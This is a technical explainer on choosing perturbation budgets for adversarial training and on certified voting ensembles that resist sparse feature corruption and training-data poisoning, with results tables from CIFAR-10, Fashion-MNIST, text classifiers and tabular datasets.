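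### How the test attack affects the choice

In their appendix, Hou and Liu repeat the CIFAR-10 tests with AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks that finds many failures PGD-20 misses. At 8/255, the accuracy of the network trained at 8/255 drops from 43.1% to 31.3%, and that of the network trained at 4/255 drops from 36.6% to 26.8%.

The network trained at 4/255 still has the smallest worst-case regret, which remains 6.6 points because it occurs on unattacked images. This network also keeps the best plain average. When half the inputs are unattacked, the lead of the network trained at 2/255 shrinks to 0.02 points, which is effectively a tie.

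The stronger attack would matter much more to a defender who requires a minimum accuracy, such as 30% at 8/255. Under PGD-20, the network trained at 4/255 meets this requirement and has the highest ordinary accuracy of the networks that do, 88.5%. Under AutoAttack, only the network trained at 8/255 meets it, and its ordinary accuracy is 84.1%.

A weak test attack can also mislead a defender who chooses a training budget by regret. In the appendix's results for FGSM, a single-step attack, training at 2/255 has the lowest worst-case regret, at 5.0 points, and the best plain average. FGSM misses many of the failures at 8/255, so light training looks better than it is.

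Hou and Liu's specialists may also have been less robust than they could have been. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, trained a ResNet-18 on the same images at 8/255. At that budget, its accuracy was 50.6% under PGD-20 and 47.0% under AutoAttack. Those figures are 7.5 and 15.7 points higher than Hou and Liu's, while ordinary accuracy was only 1.9 points lower. One likely reason is that Tao and colleagues used held-out images to decide when to stop training. Hou and Liu trained for 200 passes through the data and mention no such step, and long adversarial training tends to make a network less robust on new images.

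If better training raised the 8/255 specialist's accuracy at 8/255 by more than 4.5 points and changed nothing else in the table, training at 8/255 would have the smallest worst regret. Better training would presumably help the 4/255 specialist too, so the choice of budget may stay the same, but a defender should tune each specialist properly before comparing them.

### Other images, a wider network and text

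Hou and Liu repeated the PGD-20 comparison on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and somewhat larger pictures. They also used a much wider network, WideResNet-28-10. The table gives the worst regret for three training budgets and the best choice under each of the two averages. Training at 0 or 1/255 never has the smallest worst regret.

| Images and network | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Best plain average | Best if half unattacked |
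|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 14.4 | 6.6 | 11.0 | 4/255 | 2/255 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 16.8 | 5.3 | 9.0 | 4/255 | 4/255 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 9.3 | 14.3 | 19.8 | 2/255 | 2/255 |
| CIFAR-100, wide | 12.1 | 11.2 | 18.1 | 4/255 | 2/255 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 15.3 | 5.0 | 8.9 | 4/255 | 4/255 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, wide | 24.3 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 4/255 | 4/255 |

The exception is ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, where training at 4/255 lowers ordinary accuracy from 75.4% to 61.1%. This drop is more than twice the one on CIFAR-10, so the best compromise is 2/255 instead. With the wide network, accuracy drops by 11.2 points, and 4/255 is again the best compromise, but only narrowly. The number of classes can't fully explain the larger drops, since Tiny-ImageNet has twice as many classes and accuracy there drops by only about 5 points.

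In 24 of the 30 columns of results across the six cases, the network trained for the tested budget is the most accurate. In the other six columns, the network trained for the next larger budget is the most accurate. Some of these leads are tiny, but the pattern suggests that training for a slightly larger budget than the adversary uses reduces accuracy little when an attack does occur. It mainly reduces accuracy on unattacked images.

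Hou and Liu also tested a text classifier that sorts news articles by topic. The attack, TextFooler, replaces words with similar ones, and the budget is a threshold for how different the replacements may be. The specialist trained at the highest threshold, 0.9, had an ordinary accuracy of 93.1%, only 1.1 points below the classifier trained at threshold 0. It was the best of the six specialists at every threshold from 0.3 upwards, and its worst regret was 3.2 points, the lowest of the six. When training for robustness reduces ordinary accuracy this little, training for the largest budget is a reasonable choice.

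### The largest budget in the range

In the ResNet-18 results for CIFAR-10, as in the earlier table of invented error rates, the training budget with the lowest worst regret depends on the largest budget considered. If 8/255 is left out, the best training budget is 2/255, with a worst regret of 4.1 points. If 4/255 is also left out, the best is 1/255, with a worst regret of 2.5 points. In each case, the best training budget is half the largest budget considered.

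Turning this into a rule would be a mistake. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of greyscale pictures of clothing, at budgets of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The two nonzero budgets allow large changes, since 0.1 is about 25/255. The attack was PGD-20 with three random starting points per image, and the accuracies are again in per cent.

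| Trained at | No attack | 0.1 | 0.2 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 75.3 |
| 0.1 | 86.0 | 73.0 | 8.4 | 59.9 |
| 0.2 | 84.4 | 75.3 | 68.2 | 7.2 |

In Durgule's experiment, training for half of the largest budget would be a very poor choice. The network trained at 0.1 keeps 73% accuracy at its own budget but only 8% at twice that, while training at 0.2 lowers ordinary accuracy by only another 1.6 points. The regret when the true budget is twice the tuned one is about 60 points, compared with 6.5 points for the network trained at 4/255 in Hou and Liu's CIFAR-10 results. Defenders therefore need to measure regret beyond the tuned budget on their own data.

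But if the defender in Durgule's example could rule out every attack above 0.1, training at 0.1 would have the smaller worst regret, at 5.6 points compared with 7.2. The choice therefore depends on whether the defender believes attacks of size 0.2 are possible, and that belief can't come from an accuracy table.

The spacing of the test budgets also affects averages. Hou and Liu's main budgets double at each step, so a plain average gives three fifths of the weight to budgets of 2/255 or less. They also report results at 5/255, 6/255 and 7/255, all in the upper half of the range. Adding these three columns to the CIFAR-10 average puts the network trained at 8/255 ahead, with 64.0% compared with 63.2% for the one trained at 4/255.

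Worst regret is less sensitive to this. At the three added budgets, the network trained at 4/255 falls behind the one trained at 8/255 by 1.9, 3.9 and 5.4 points, all less than the 4/255 network's regret at 8/255. However, training specialists at 5/255, 6/255 and 7/255 might raise the envelope at those budgets and so increase these regrets.

### Training for still larger attacks

Ordinary accuracy keeps falling as the training budget rises beyond 8/255. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, measured it on CIFAR-10 for training budgets up to 16/255. SORA is a fast form of adversarial training that attacks each batch in a single step and adjusts the step size according to how sharply the loss surface curves. The table compares it with N-FGSM, another single-step method, which adds random noise to the image before the step. Accuracy under attack was measured with 10-step PGD,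 presumably at each network's own training budget, since it falls as that budget rises.

| Trained at | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORA, no attack | 87.9 | 79.9 | 72.2 | 67.7 |
| SORA, attacked | 66.9 | 48.6 | 37.3 | 27.1 |
| N-FGSM, no attack | 87.4 | 79.1 | 69.4 | 61.2 |
| N-FGSM, attacked | 66.4 | 48.7 | 37.5 | 29.2 |

At 4/255, ordinary accuracy is close to Hou and Liu's 88.5%. Raising the training budget to 8/255 lowers it by 8 points, compared with 4.4 in their table. Their 8/255 specialist was more accurate on ordinary images and less robust, so two networks with the same nominal training budget can differ in how they trade accuracy for robustness.

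How much ordinary accuracy falls with a larger budget also depends on the training method. Raising the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowers ordinary accuracy by 12 points with SORA and by 18 with N-FGSM, though N-FGSM gains about 2 points under attack.

High ordinary accuracy at a large training budget can also be a warning sign. When trained at 16/255, ATAS, another single-step method in the comparison, had 83.9% ordinary accuracy but only 8.9% accuracy under attack. A fourth method, MultiGrad, had 74.9% ordinary accuracy and 0% under attack. Teymourian and colleagues call this catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to withstand the single-step attack used in training but has almost no resistance to a multi-step one. A defender who plotted only ordinary accuracy against the training budget would conclude that these methods had avoided the trade-off.

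These results also roughly show what happens when the range extends to 16/255. An undefended network of this size has an ordinary accuracy of about 95%, and training with SORA lowers this by around 15 points at 8/255, 23 at 12/255 and 27 at 16/255. The network trained at 8/255 still had 14.2% accuracy against an attack of 17/255. Its accuracy at 16/255 should be at least that high, which is at most 13 points below that of the network trained at 16/255. Of these three training budgets, 8/255 therefore has the smallest worst regret, at about 15 points. The comparison leaves out 4/255, because the network trained at that budget would first need to be tested at 16/255.

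### When the training images are already altered

Training against attacks larger than the adversary's limit normally makes little sense, because it gives up ordinary accuracy to resist changes that the adversary cannot make. Tao and colleagues identify an exception, in which the adversary can alter both training and test images by up to ε but leaves the training labels correct. Adversarial training at ε may then fail to protect against test-time attacks of size ε.

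The adversary achieves this by making the training images easier to classify. In the earlier example with one strong feature of mean 1.5 and a hundred weak ones of mean 0.2, suppose the adversary shifts every feature of the training data by 0.3 towards the correct class. The means become 1.8 and 0.5. The best classifier for a budget of 0.3 sets each weight to the mean minus 0.3, which gives 1.5 and 0.2. The classifier tuned to no attack has the same weights, and its error on real data under an attack of 0.3 was 53.2%.

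Training removes the weak features only if the designer sets a budget of at least 0.5. The error at 0.3 then returns to 11.5%. Tao and colleagues prove more generally that, for this kind of data, the designer needs a budget of ε + η if the weak features have mean η. In their model, a shift towards the wrong class doesn't cause this harm, because training at ε still removes the weak features.

For arbitrary data, they show that a budget of 2ε is enough. Each original training image lies within ε of its altered version, so every image within ε of the original lies within 2ε of the altered one. The worst loss within 2ε of the altered image is therefore at least as high as the worst loss within ε of the original, so if training makes the first small, the second is small too. The argument requires correct labels and the same measure of distance for both kinds of change. If the limit is a for the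 training images and b for the test images, the same reasoning gives a budget of a + b.

Tao and colleagues state that training at 2ε is enough to ensure robustness at ε, but their proof supports a weaker claim. The proof gives an upper bound on the loss on the original training images, and this bound is useful only if training at 2ε succeeds. Suppose all examples of one class are at 0 and all those of the other are at 3ε. A classifier can resist attacks of size ε perfectly, but no classifier can resist attacks of size 2ε on both classes. Training at 2ε could therefore produce a classifier that always gives the more common label. The bound also doesn't cover new images, on which a network may do worse than on its training set.

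In their main experiment, Tao and colleagues altered every CIFAR-10 training image by up to 8/255, choosing each change to lower the loss of a lightly robust helper network trained at 2/255. They then trained new networks on the altered images and attacked those networks at 8/255.

| Training images | Trained at | No attack | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8/255 | 82.2 | 50.6 | 47.0 |
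| Altered | 8/255 | 88.1 | 37.6 | 35.4 |
| Altered | 14/255 | 80.0 | 52.9 | 48.6 |

Training at 14/255 recovers all the lost robustness but lowers ordinary accuracy by 8 points. It was the best of the budgets tested between 8/255 and 16/255, and the suggested budget in practice is 1.5 to 1.75 times the attack budget. The alteration is hard to notice with the usual checks because it raises ordinary accuracy by 6 points.

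This works well only if the adversary controls most of the data. For a network trained at 8/255, accuracy under PGD-20 was 43.7% when Tao and colleagues altered 80% of the images and 50.6% when they altered 20%, which is the same as with no alteration. They give the example of an organisation that publishes its data for outside assessment but alters all of it first so that competitors cannot easily train a robust model.

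A defender who uses someone else's data in such a situation has a reason to train with a larger budget than the expected attack's. A defender who collected the images personally would lose substantial accuracy to the extra margin, since SORA's accuracy on unaltered images falls from 79.9% at 8/255 to 72.2% at 12/255.

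## Voting over classifiers that each see part of the input

Training a network for one budget builds the designer's guess about the adversary into its weights. If the adversary can change only a limited number of features, a designer can use voting to keep the budget out of training. Each voter is a classifier that sees only some of the features, and the ensemble returns the label with the most votes. Changing a feature affects only the voters that use it, so a few changes can change only a few votes.

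Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues developed this approach in *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features Corrupted by an Adversary* (2019) while trying to detect unauthorised code from a device's electromagnetic emissions, where background noise disturbs different frequencies at different times. Their guarantees also cover an adversary with a budget of k features, who can corrupt different ones in each test input. The classifiers learn from clean data and get no feedback afterwards.

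### Many small voters or a few large ones

Suppose the designer shuffles d features, deals them into h disjoint blocks of s = d/h features each, and trains one voter on each block with any standard learning algorithm. If the adversary then changes k features, at most k blocks contain a changed feature. Every other voter receives the same values as before and gives the same answer. In the worst case, each affected voter had been right and switches to the most popular wrong label. Each switch takes a vote from the correct label and gives it to its rival, which reduces the margin by 2. The ensemble is therefore still right if

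votes for the correct label − votes for the most popular wrong label > 2k.

With 100 features, a designer could have twenty voters that see five features each. Suppose 17 of them are right on some input and the other three agree on a wrong label. The margin is 14, so the result survives six changed votes, which leave it at 11 to 9 at worst. A seventh could produce a tie. The designer could instead have five voters that see twenty features each. These have more information, so suppose all five are right. The margin is only 5, and the result survives two changed votes, but a third could leave it at 2 to 3.

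Smaller blocks tolerate more changes only if the voters stay accurate enough. If a fraction q of the voters is correct and the rest agree on one wrong label, the condition becomes k < h(q − ½). Doubling the number of voters therefore helps as long as it reduces q − ½ by less than half. In the example, 20 voters of whom 14 are correct tolerate more changes than five voters who are all correct.

The best block size depends on how the information is spread across the features. In the earlier example with 10,000 equally weak features, a vote among 10,000 single-feature voters has an error of about 21% without an attack and about 28% when the adversary changes ten features. With 100 voters of 100 features each, the error without an attack is about the same, but ten changes raise it to around 90%. The more heavily truncated sum does better than either vote, with an error of 16.6% without an attack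 and about 25% after ten changes, because a vote counts each voter's label but ignores how strongly the features support it. Voting has the advantage of working with any learning algorithm.

Some problems are hard to split among voters. Suppose the label depends on whether three of 1,000 features are all present, and no other feature carries the same information. A voter must see all three to be useful. Mesterharm and colleagues calculate that a randomly chosen block would need more than 793 features to have an even chance of including them. With blocks that large, changing one feature would affect about four fifths of the voters.

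### Overlapping and randomly drawn blocks

The blocks do not have to be disjoint. At the other extreme, the designer could train a voter on every possible set of s features. The fraction of voters that k changes can spoil is then

1 − C(d − k, s) / C(d, s),

where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from d. For 100 features and voters with five features each, six changes spoil 27.1% of the votes, compared with 30% for disjoint blocks. More than half of the votes stay clean up to 12 changes, compared with nine for disjoint blocks.

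Mesterharm and colleagues prove that no other choice of blocks of this size leaves a larger fraction of voters clean. After the adversary has changed i features, each clean voter uses at least s of the remaining d − i, so some feature must be used by at least a fraction s/(d − i) of the clean voters. The adversary changes that feature next, and repeating this k times spoils at least the fraction of voters given by the formula. With five-feature voters and 100 features, the adversary can therefore always spoil more than half of the voters with 13 well-chosen changes.

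Training a voter on every set would take about 75 million voters in this example, so a practical version draws a few hundred sets at random. This is the random subspace method, a standard way of building ensembles. On average, an adversary spoils the same fraction of votes as with the full collection, but one who knows which sets the designer drew can spoil more. With 500 voters that each use five of the 100 features, the average feature is used by 25 voters, while the most heavily used feature probably has around 37. Mesterharm and colleagues recommend their other schemes against a strong adversary. The guarantees they plot for random blocks are averages over the draw, so they don't hold against an adversary who exploits the actual blocks.

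Another scheme takes one block and repeatedly shifts every feature number in it by one, wrapping around at the end. With 100 features and blocks of five, this gives up to 100 voters, with each feature in five of them. An adversary who corrupts k features can spoil at most 5k of the 100 votes. This is the same share as with disjoint blocks, but the scheme allows many more voters. Mesterharm and colleagues had not finished evaluating it.

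*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (2019) approximates the vote over all sets with a single network, which classifies many copies of an image, each with most of its pixels randomly deleted. The sets of remaining pixels are a fresh random sample of all possible sets, so the result estimates the full vote, and the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. According to *FocusBranch* (2026), voting and ablation are also among the main ways to certify robustness for text, where the adversary replaces a limited number of words.

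### Choosing the block size from clean data

The counting argument makes it possible to bound robust error without running an attack. Take m clean test examples that played no part in training, and let F(k) be the fraction whose margin is 2k or less. With disjoint blocks, Mesterharm and colleagues show that

R(f, k) ≤ F(k) + ε,

except with probability at most exp(−2mε²). (Here ε is a statistical allowance, not a perturbation radius.) For overlapping blocks, the threshold is twice the largest number of voters that k changes can spoil. The voters' mistakes do not have to be independent, because the bound simply counts the margins that occur.

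In one example, 25 classifiers vote on whether an Arial character is italic. The vote was wrong on about 6% of the 5,248 test characters, and counting the small margins shows that five corrupt features could raise this error to at most 10%. Extending the bound to new characters with 99% confidence adds ε = 2.1 percentage points, so the robust error with five corrupt features is at most about 12%.

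The designer can also use F(k) to choose the block size, by training an ensemble for each candidate size and computing F(k) on a validation set. Larger blocks make the individual classifiers more accurate, but each corrupt feature then spoils a larger share of the votes. Mesterharm and colleagues report a "sweet spot" on the validation set where these effects balance, even though the number of corrupt features is usually unknown.

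This helps but does not settle the choice, because the best block size depends on k. In the example with 100 features, suppose there are more inputs on which all five larger voters are right than inputs on which a majority of the twenty smaller voters are right. The larger blocks are then better at k = 0 and worse at k = 6. Mesterharm and colleagues give no rule for weighing one value of k against another, but they note that a designer with a probability for each k can average the bounds, which is the best-average aim from the first section. A designer without probabilities could pick the block size with the smallest worst regret on the F(k) curves. The final error bound should come from data that the designer did not use to choose the block size.

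### Results on eight datasets

Mesterharm and colleagues compared voting against a random forest (an average of many decision trees) trained on all the features. Each voter was also a random forest. For disjoint blocks, they tried between 3 and 31 voters and reported the best result. For random blocks, they used 500 voters with roughly the same number of features each. The simulated adversary changed up to 35 features, favouring informative ones, and moved each to the extreme value on the opposite side of its average.

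| Task | Features | Voting compared with one random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Arduino Uno, operating mode | 1,024 | Much better under attack; the forest ends up wrong about half the time |
| Raspberry Pi, operating mode | 1,024 | Slightly worse at first, much better beyond 10 changes |
| Smart meter, operating mode | 512 | Largely unaffected by the attack, unlike the forest |
| Italic Arial characters | 409 | Error rises very slowly; far ahead at 35 changes |
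| Botnet attack | 115 | Tolerates about twice as many changes, then declines quickly beyond 20 |
| Floor of a building, from Wi-Fi signals | 520 | The attack barely affects any method |
| Marital status, from census data | 68 | Less accurate without an attack, better from the first change |
| Type of forest cover | 54 | Better at one and two changes |

The botnet result is surprising because the disjoint voters had only about six features each. It suggests that many of the features carry the same information. Splitting the features reduced accuracy much more on the census data. The best number of voters there was three, because accuracy without an attack fell quickly with more. Three voters can guarantee an answer against only one corrupt feature. On forest cover, every method did worse than always predicting the most common label once the adversary changed more than two features.

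These results probably overstate the robustness of all the methods, because the simulated adversary did not tailor its changes to the voters. The worst-case bounds for the Arduino and the Raspberry Pi were much weaker than the measured results. Both the results and the bounds assume that each feature can fail independently. If the designer computes several features from one measurement, a single fault can corrupt all of them, so Mesterharm and colleagues advise putting such features in the same block.

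### A certificate for every input

The margin also gives a certificate for a single input whose correct label is unknown. Let n₁ be the number of votes for the winning label and n₂ the number for the runner-up. With disjoint blocks, the answer cannot change under any attack on up to

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

features, where the brackets mean rounding down and t is 1 if a tie goes to the runner-up and 0 if it goes to the winner. A 17–3 vote is therefore safe against six or seven changes, depending on the tie rule.

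The certificates from a single trained ensemble give a lower bound on robust accuracy at every budget k, and training does not require a value for k. But no certificate can exceed half the number of voters, so choosing h is still much like tuning a budget.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2024), in *Provable Robustness against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, measured this trade-off for their method, Feature Partition Aggregation. On CIFAR-10, each of h small networks receives every h-th pixel, so its input comes from across the whole image. The results below are a selection from the paper's supplement and cover ensembles of different sizes. A median certificate of 8 means that the ensemble classifies at least half of the test images correctly and certifies them against changes to any eight pixels.

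| Voters | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Median certificate (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 91.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 86.1 | 4 |
| 25 | 78.7 | 8 |
| 55 | 70.4 | 10 |
| 115 | 62.4 | 11 |
| 250 | 53.3 | 4 |

Going from 5 to 25 voters lowers ordinary accuracy by 13 points and raises the median certificate by six pixels. Going from 25 to 115 lowers accuracy by another 16 points and raises the certificate by only three more pixels. With 250 voters, each network sees only about four of the 1,024 pixels, and both measures get worse.

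*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) points out that the median leaves out much of the curve. The Weather data are an example. The task is to predict a temperature to within 3°C from 128 features, using the median of the voters' predictions, and the same counting argument applies. With 11 voters, Hammoudeh and Lowd certified 78.9% of predictions against one corrupt feature and 58.9% against three, but 11 voters cannot certify any prediction against more than five. With 31 voters, they certified 61.9% against one, 52.7% against three and 36.8% against six.

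A defender who picks 31 voters gives up 17 points of guaranteed accuracy if the true budget is one feature. One who picks 11 voters gives up 36.8 points if it is six. The larger ensemble therefore has the smaller worst regret of the two if the range includes six, and the smaller ensemble does if the range ends at three. These are regrets in guaranteed accuracy only. An input without a certificate may still survive most attacks, so the regrets in actual robust accuracy could be quite different. (Combining votes with different block sizes is another option, which the next section covers.)

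Disjoint blocks also compare well with randomized ablation. At a median certificate of ten pixels on CIFAR-10, Feature Partition Aggregation had an ordinary accuracy of 75.0%, compared with 64.7% for the best version of ablation that Hammoudeh and Lowd tested. It certified an image in about 7 milliseconds, while ablation took 5.4 seconds because it needs up to 100,000 network evaluations per image. On the Weather data, its best median certificate was four features, compared with one for ablation. Decision trees, which ablation does not support, may explain part of that gap, but disjoint blocks still did better when Hammoudeh and Lowd restricted both methods to linear models.

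Overlapping blocks added little. On the Weather data, overlap raised the certified share for the 11-voter setting from 78.9% to 80.7% with one corrupted feature, but lowered it from 19.4% to 17.5% with five. Overlap also required 11 times as many voters.

Voting over ablated or partitioned images may not give the best curve of certified accuracy against budget. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* proposes Box-NN, a classifier that relies on how the data are distributed. On two collections of small greyscale images, Box-NN had higher certified accuracy than any single setting of randomized ablation over a large range of budgets, though not at the smallest ones.

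### Splitting the training examples

Each voter in Feature Partition Aggregation also trains on only its own features. The certificate therefore holds even if the adversary alters the same k features in every training example as well as in the test input. A compromised sensor that can falsify one feature everywhere counts as a single corrupt feature. However, the guarantee assumes correct training labels, because every voter uses all of them and one false label could affect the whole ensemble.

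An adversary who can insert or delete whole training examples requires a different split. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the examples, rather than the features, among the voters. A fixed function of each example's content determines its part, so adding or removing one example never moves the others. Each insertion or deletion then affects one voter, and the certificate has the same form as before. Altering an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may land in a different part.

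Levine and Feizi also treat an adversary who can change only the labels. Every voter can then safely learn to recognise visual patterns from all the images, without their labels, and only the labels need to be split among the voters. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results. The median certificate counts changed labels for this adversary, and insertions and deletions for the other.

| Voters | Accuracy, any change (%) | Median certificate | Accuracy, labels only (%) | Median certificate |
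|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.2 | 9 | 90.9 | 25 |
| 250 | 55.7 | 5 | 90.3 | 124 |
| 1,000 | 44.5 | none | 89.0 | 392 |

When the adversary can make any change, using more voters lowers both accuracy and the median certificate. With 1,000 voters, each network trains on about 50 images and is right only 23% of the time. If the images are trustworthy, a voter with about 50 labels is right 76% of the time, and going from 50 to 1,000 voters lowers the ensemble's accuracy by only 1.9 points, so the defender can prepare for a very large budget without losing much accuracy. The loss from overestimating the budget therefore depends mainly on how much accuracy each voter loses when it gets less data.

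*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that a limit of this kind applies to every method. Under the conjecture, if classifying an input correctly takes at least n clean examples, the number of changes a training set of N examples can tolerate is at most proportional to N/n. If this is true, splitting the data and voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as the voters learn from as few examples as any method can.

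### Counting the votes twice

A plain vote ignores voters who choose neither of the two leading labels. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round in which every voter chooses between those two labels using the scores it already computed, so no retraining is needed.

Suppose 100 voters give 40 votes to "cat", 30 to "dog" and 10 to each of three other labels. In a plain vote, "cat" leads by 10, so it still wins after any four votes change. In a second round between the top two labels, "cat" wins 60 to 40 if 20 of the remaining 30 voters prefer it to "dog", and that result holds after any nine votes change. The adversary could also attack the first round, either by pushing "cat" out of the top two, which takes at least 14 changes, or by replacing "dog" with a label that beats "cat", which takes at least ten. The certificate has to cover all three attacks,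 so it is nine.

Rezaei and colleagues found the largest gains at large budgets. With 250 voters on CIFAR-10, the share of test images certified against 40 insertions or deletions rose from 19.0% to 23.2%. With 1,200 voters on handwritten digits, the share certified against 500 rose from 32.4% to 37.2%. Accuracy without an attack can fall slightly because the second round includes less reliable voters. Hammoudeh and Lowd applied the same rule to pixels, which raised the best median certificate on CIFAR-10 from 11 to 13 pixels.

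With the run-off, the defender must still choose the number of voters. With 50 voters, the run-off certified 49.1% of CIFAR-10 images against ten changes and 21.3% against twenty. With 250, it certified fewer against ten changes (46.1%) but more against twenty (37.9%), and it was less accurate without an attack.

Rezaei and colleagues also report a much larger gain, of up to 27.7 points over *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), which lets the training parts overlap. This gain comes from a version in which each of 50 voters averages 32 networks trained from different random starting points, and very little of it comes from the run-off. This version certified 47.6% of CIFAR-10 images against twenty changes, but with 16 networks per voter the figure was only 27.5%. In the other settings where they doubled the networks per voter,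 the certified share changed by less than one point. The 47.6% figure therefore needs an independent check before anyone relies on it.

### How pessimistic the certificates are

All these certificates assume that a single change gives the adversary complete control of a voter. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead calculates how many changed labels each voter can withstand. The calculation is exact for sufficiently wide networks. When the voters were themselves robust, ensembles that split the data into few parts had stronger guarantees than those that split it into very many. A designer who relies on the simpler certificate may therefore split the data too finely and lose accuracy for no benefit.

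Experiments with actual attacks also suggest that the simple certificates are pessimistic. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested a vote among 20 language models after an attacker had manipulated 10% of the preference data, which records the responses people prefer. In one setting, the attack succeeded 47.0% of the time against a single model and 1.9% of the time against the vote. No certificate could cover an attack of this size, because it almost certainly affects all 20 voters. However, the result does not show how well the vote would resist an attack designed to defeat it.

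Adaptive attacks of this kind are difficult to build. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies classifiers for networks of linked items and finds that an attack designed for a single model barely lowers the accuracy of the vote. A standard gradient-based attack would have to follow the effect of each change through the random split and the training of many separate models, and the paper reports no established way to do this. As a result, accuracy measured under attacks not designed for the vote can be much higher than the certificates guarantee.

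## Voting over classifiers tuned to different budgets

A defender who has trained several specialists can run all of them on each input and return the label with the most votes. Ideally, the lightly tuned specialists keep ordinary accuracy high and the heavily tuned ones stay accurate under attack. But because each specialist sees the whole input, a single attack can affect all of them at once. Splitting the features among the specialists prevents this.

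### How far the guarantee reaches

Suppose that, on some input, each specialist gives the correct label under every attack up to its own tuned budget. If the true budget is b, every specialist tuned to b or more is right. The vote is certain to be right if these specialists make up more than half of the total. If they make up half or less, a single attack may fool all the others, making the vote wrong or tied.

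With five specialists tuned to 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, the majority vote is guaranteed only up to 2/255, because only two of the five are tuned to larger budgets. The specialist tuned to 2/255 has the same guarantee by itself.

A weighted vote is safe up to the largest budget b for which the specialists tuned to b or more hold over half the total weight. To extend the guarantee to 8/255, the defender has to give the 8/255 specialist more than half the weight, and then the other four can never outvote it. Choosing weights is therefore much like choosing a single budget to tune for.

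The guarantee's assumption is optimistic, since the CIFAR-10 specialist trained at 8/255 misclassifies 16% of images even without an attack. The specialists tuned to smaller budgets can outvote it on those images, so voting may still improve accuracy on unattacked images.

### At most twice the average error

The vote's robust error also has a simple upper bound that does not need this assumption. For specialists f₁ to fₘ with weights w₁ to wₘ that add up to 1, and for every budget b,

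R(vote, b) ≤ 2 · (w₁R(f₁, b) + … + wₘR(fₘ, b)).

To prove the bound, take any input on which the adversary can make the vote wrong, and let x′ be an altered version, within the budget b, that does so. The correct label would win if it had more than half the weight at x′, so the specialists that are wrong at x′ hold at least half the weight. The adversary can fool each of these specialists within the budget by using x′. So the total weight of the specialists that the adversary can fool is at least ½ on every input where the vote fails, and at least 0 on all other inputs. The average of this total over all inputs is therefore at least ½ · R(vote, b). That average also equals w₁R(f₁, b) + … + wₘR(fₘ, b), which gives the bound.

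Without an attack, this result is old. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) calls it well known, and *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) obtains it from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average. *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (Viallard, Vidot and colleagues, 2021) proves a two-class version in which the adversary picks from a finite sample of random changes. The proof above covers all changes within the budget because it needs only one x′ that works.

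The factor of two is close to the best possible in general. Suppose that on 30% of inputs a single change fools two of three voters, with each pair equally common, and that the other inputs are safe. The majority vote is then wrong on 30% of inputs, 1.5 times the 20% error of each voter. As the number of voters grows, with just over half of them fooled together each time, this ratio approaches 2.

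On the CIFAR-10 specialists the bound is weak. Their average error without an attack is 9.6%, so an equally weighted vote is wrong on at most 19.3% of the test images. With the errors measured under PGD-20, the bound is 42% at 1/255, 72% at 2/255 and over 100%, and so useless, at 4/255. One reason is that each specialist's robust error assumes a change to the image made for that specialist, while fooling the vote takes a single change that fools specialists with half the total weight. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* notes that the bound also depends only on the voters' average error, so it is poor whenever all the voters are, even if their errors would cancel out in the vote.

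The bound holds for any number of classes, because the proof does not use that number. With two classes, all wrong votes go to the same label, but with more they can be split, so the correct label can win with less than half the weight. If it has 40%, it loses only when a single wrong label also gets at least 40%. The adversary then has to push several specialists towards the same wrong label, so the vote may do better than either the bound or the guarantee suggests.

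### When the vote is just the middle specialist

In the earlier Gaussian example, with one strong feature and a hundred weak ones, a vote among the three specialists achieves nothing. Let s be the value of the strong feature and t the sum of the weak ones. Each specialist answers with the sign of its score:

- tuned to 0: 1.5s + 0.2t
- tuned to 0.1: 1.4s + 0.1t
- tuned to 0.3: 1.2s, which has the same sign as s.

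The score of the specialist tuned to 0.1 is 0.5 times the score of the one tuned to 0, plus 0.65s. Because both multipliers are positive, this specialist agrees with the other two whenever they agree with each other. When they disagree, it has the deciding vote. The majority therefore matches its answer on every input, attacked or not, so the vote has the same error rates, including 34.6% at ε = 0.3, and the same worst regret of 23.1 points. The specialist tuned to 0.3 had a worst regret of only 6.1 points.

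Adding more specialists to the vote does not help because, ties aside, every weighted vote in this example gives the same answers as one of its members. Each specialist answers with the sign of s + rt, where r is the ratio of the weak weight to the strong one. This ratio falls from 0.133 at a tuned budget of 0 to zero at 0.2 and above. For any given input, s + rt changes sign at most once as r falls, so the answers switch at most once when the specialists are ordered by tuned budget. With an odd number of equal votes, the result therefore matches the middle specialist's answer. With unequal votes, it matches the answer of the specialist at which the accumulated voting weight passes half the total.

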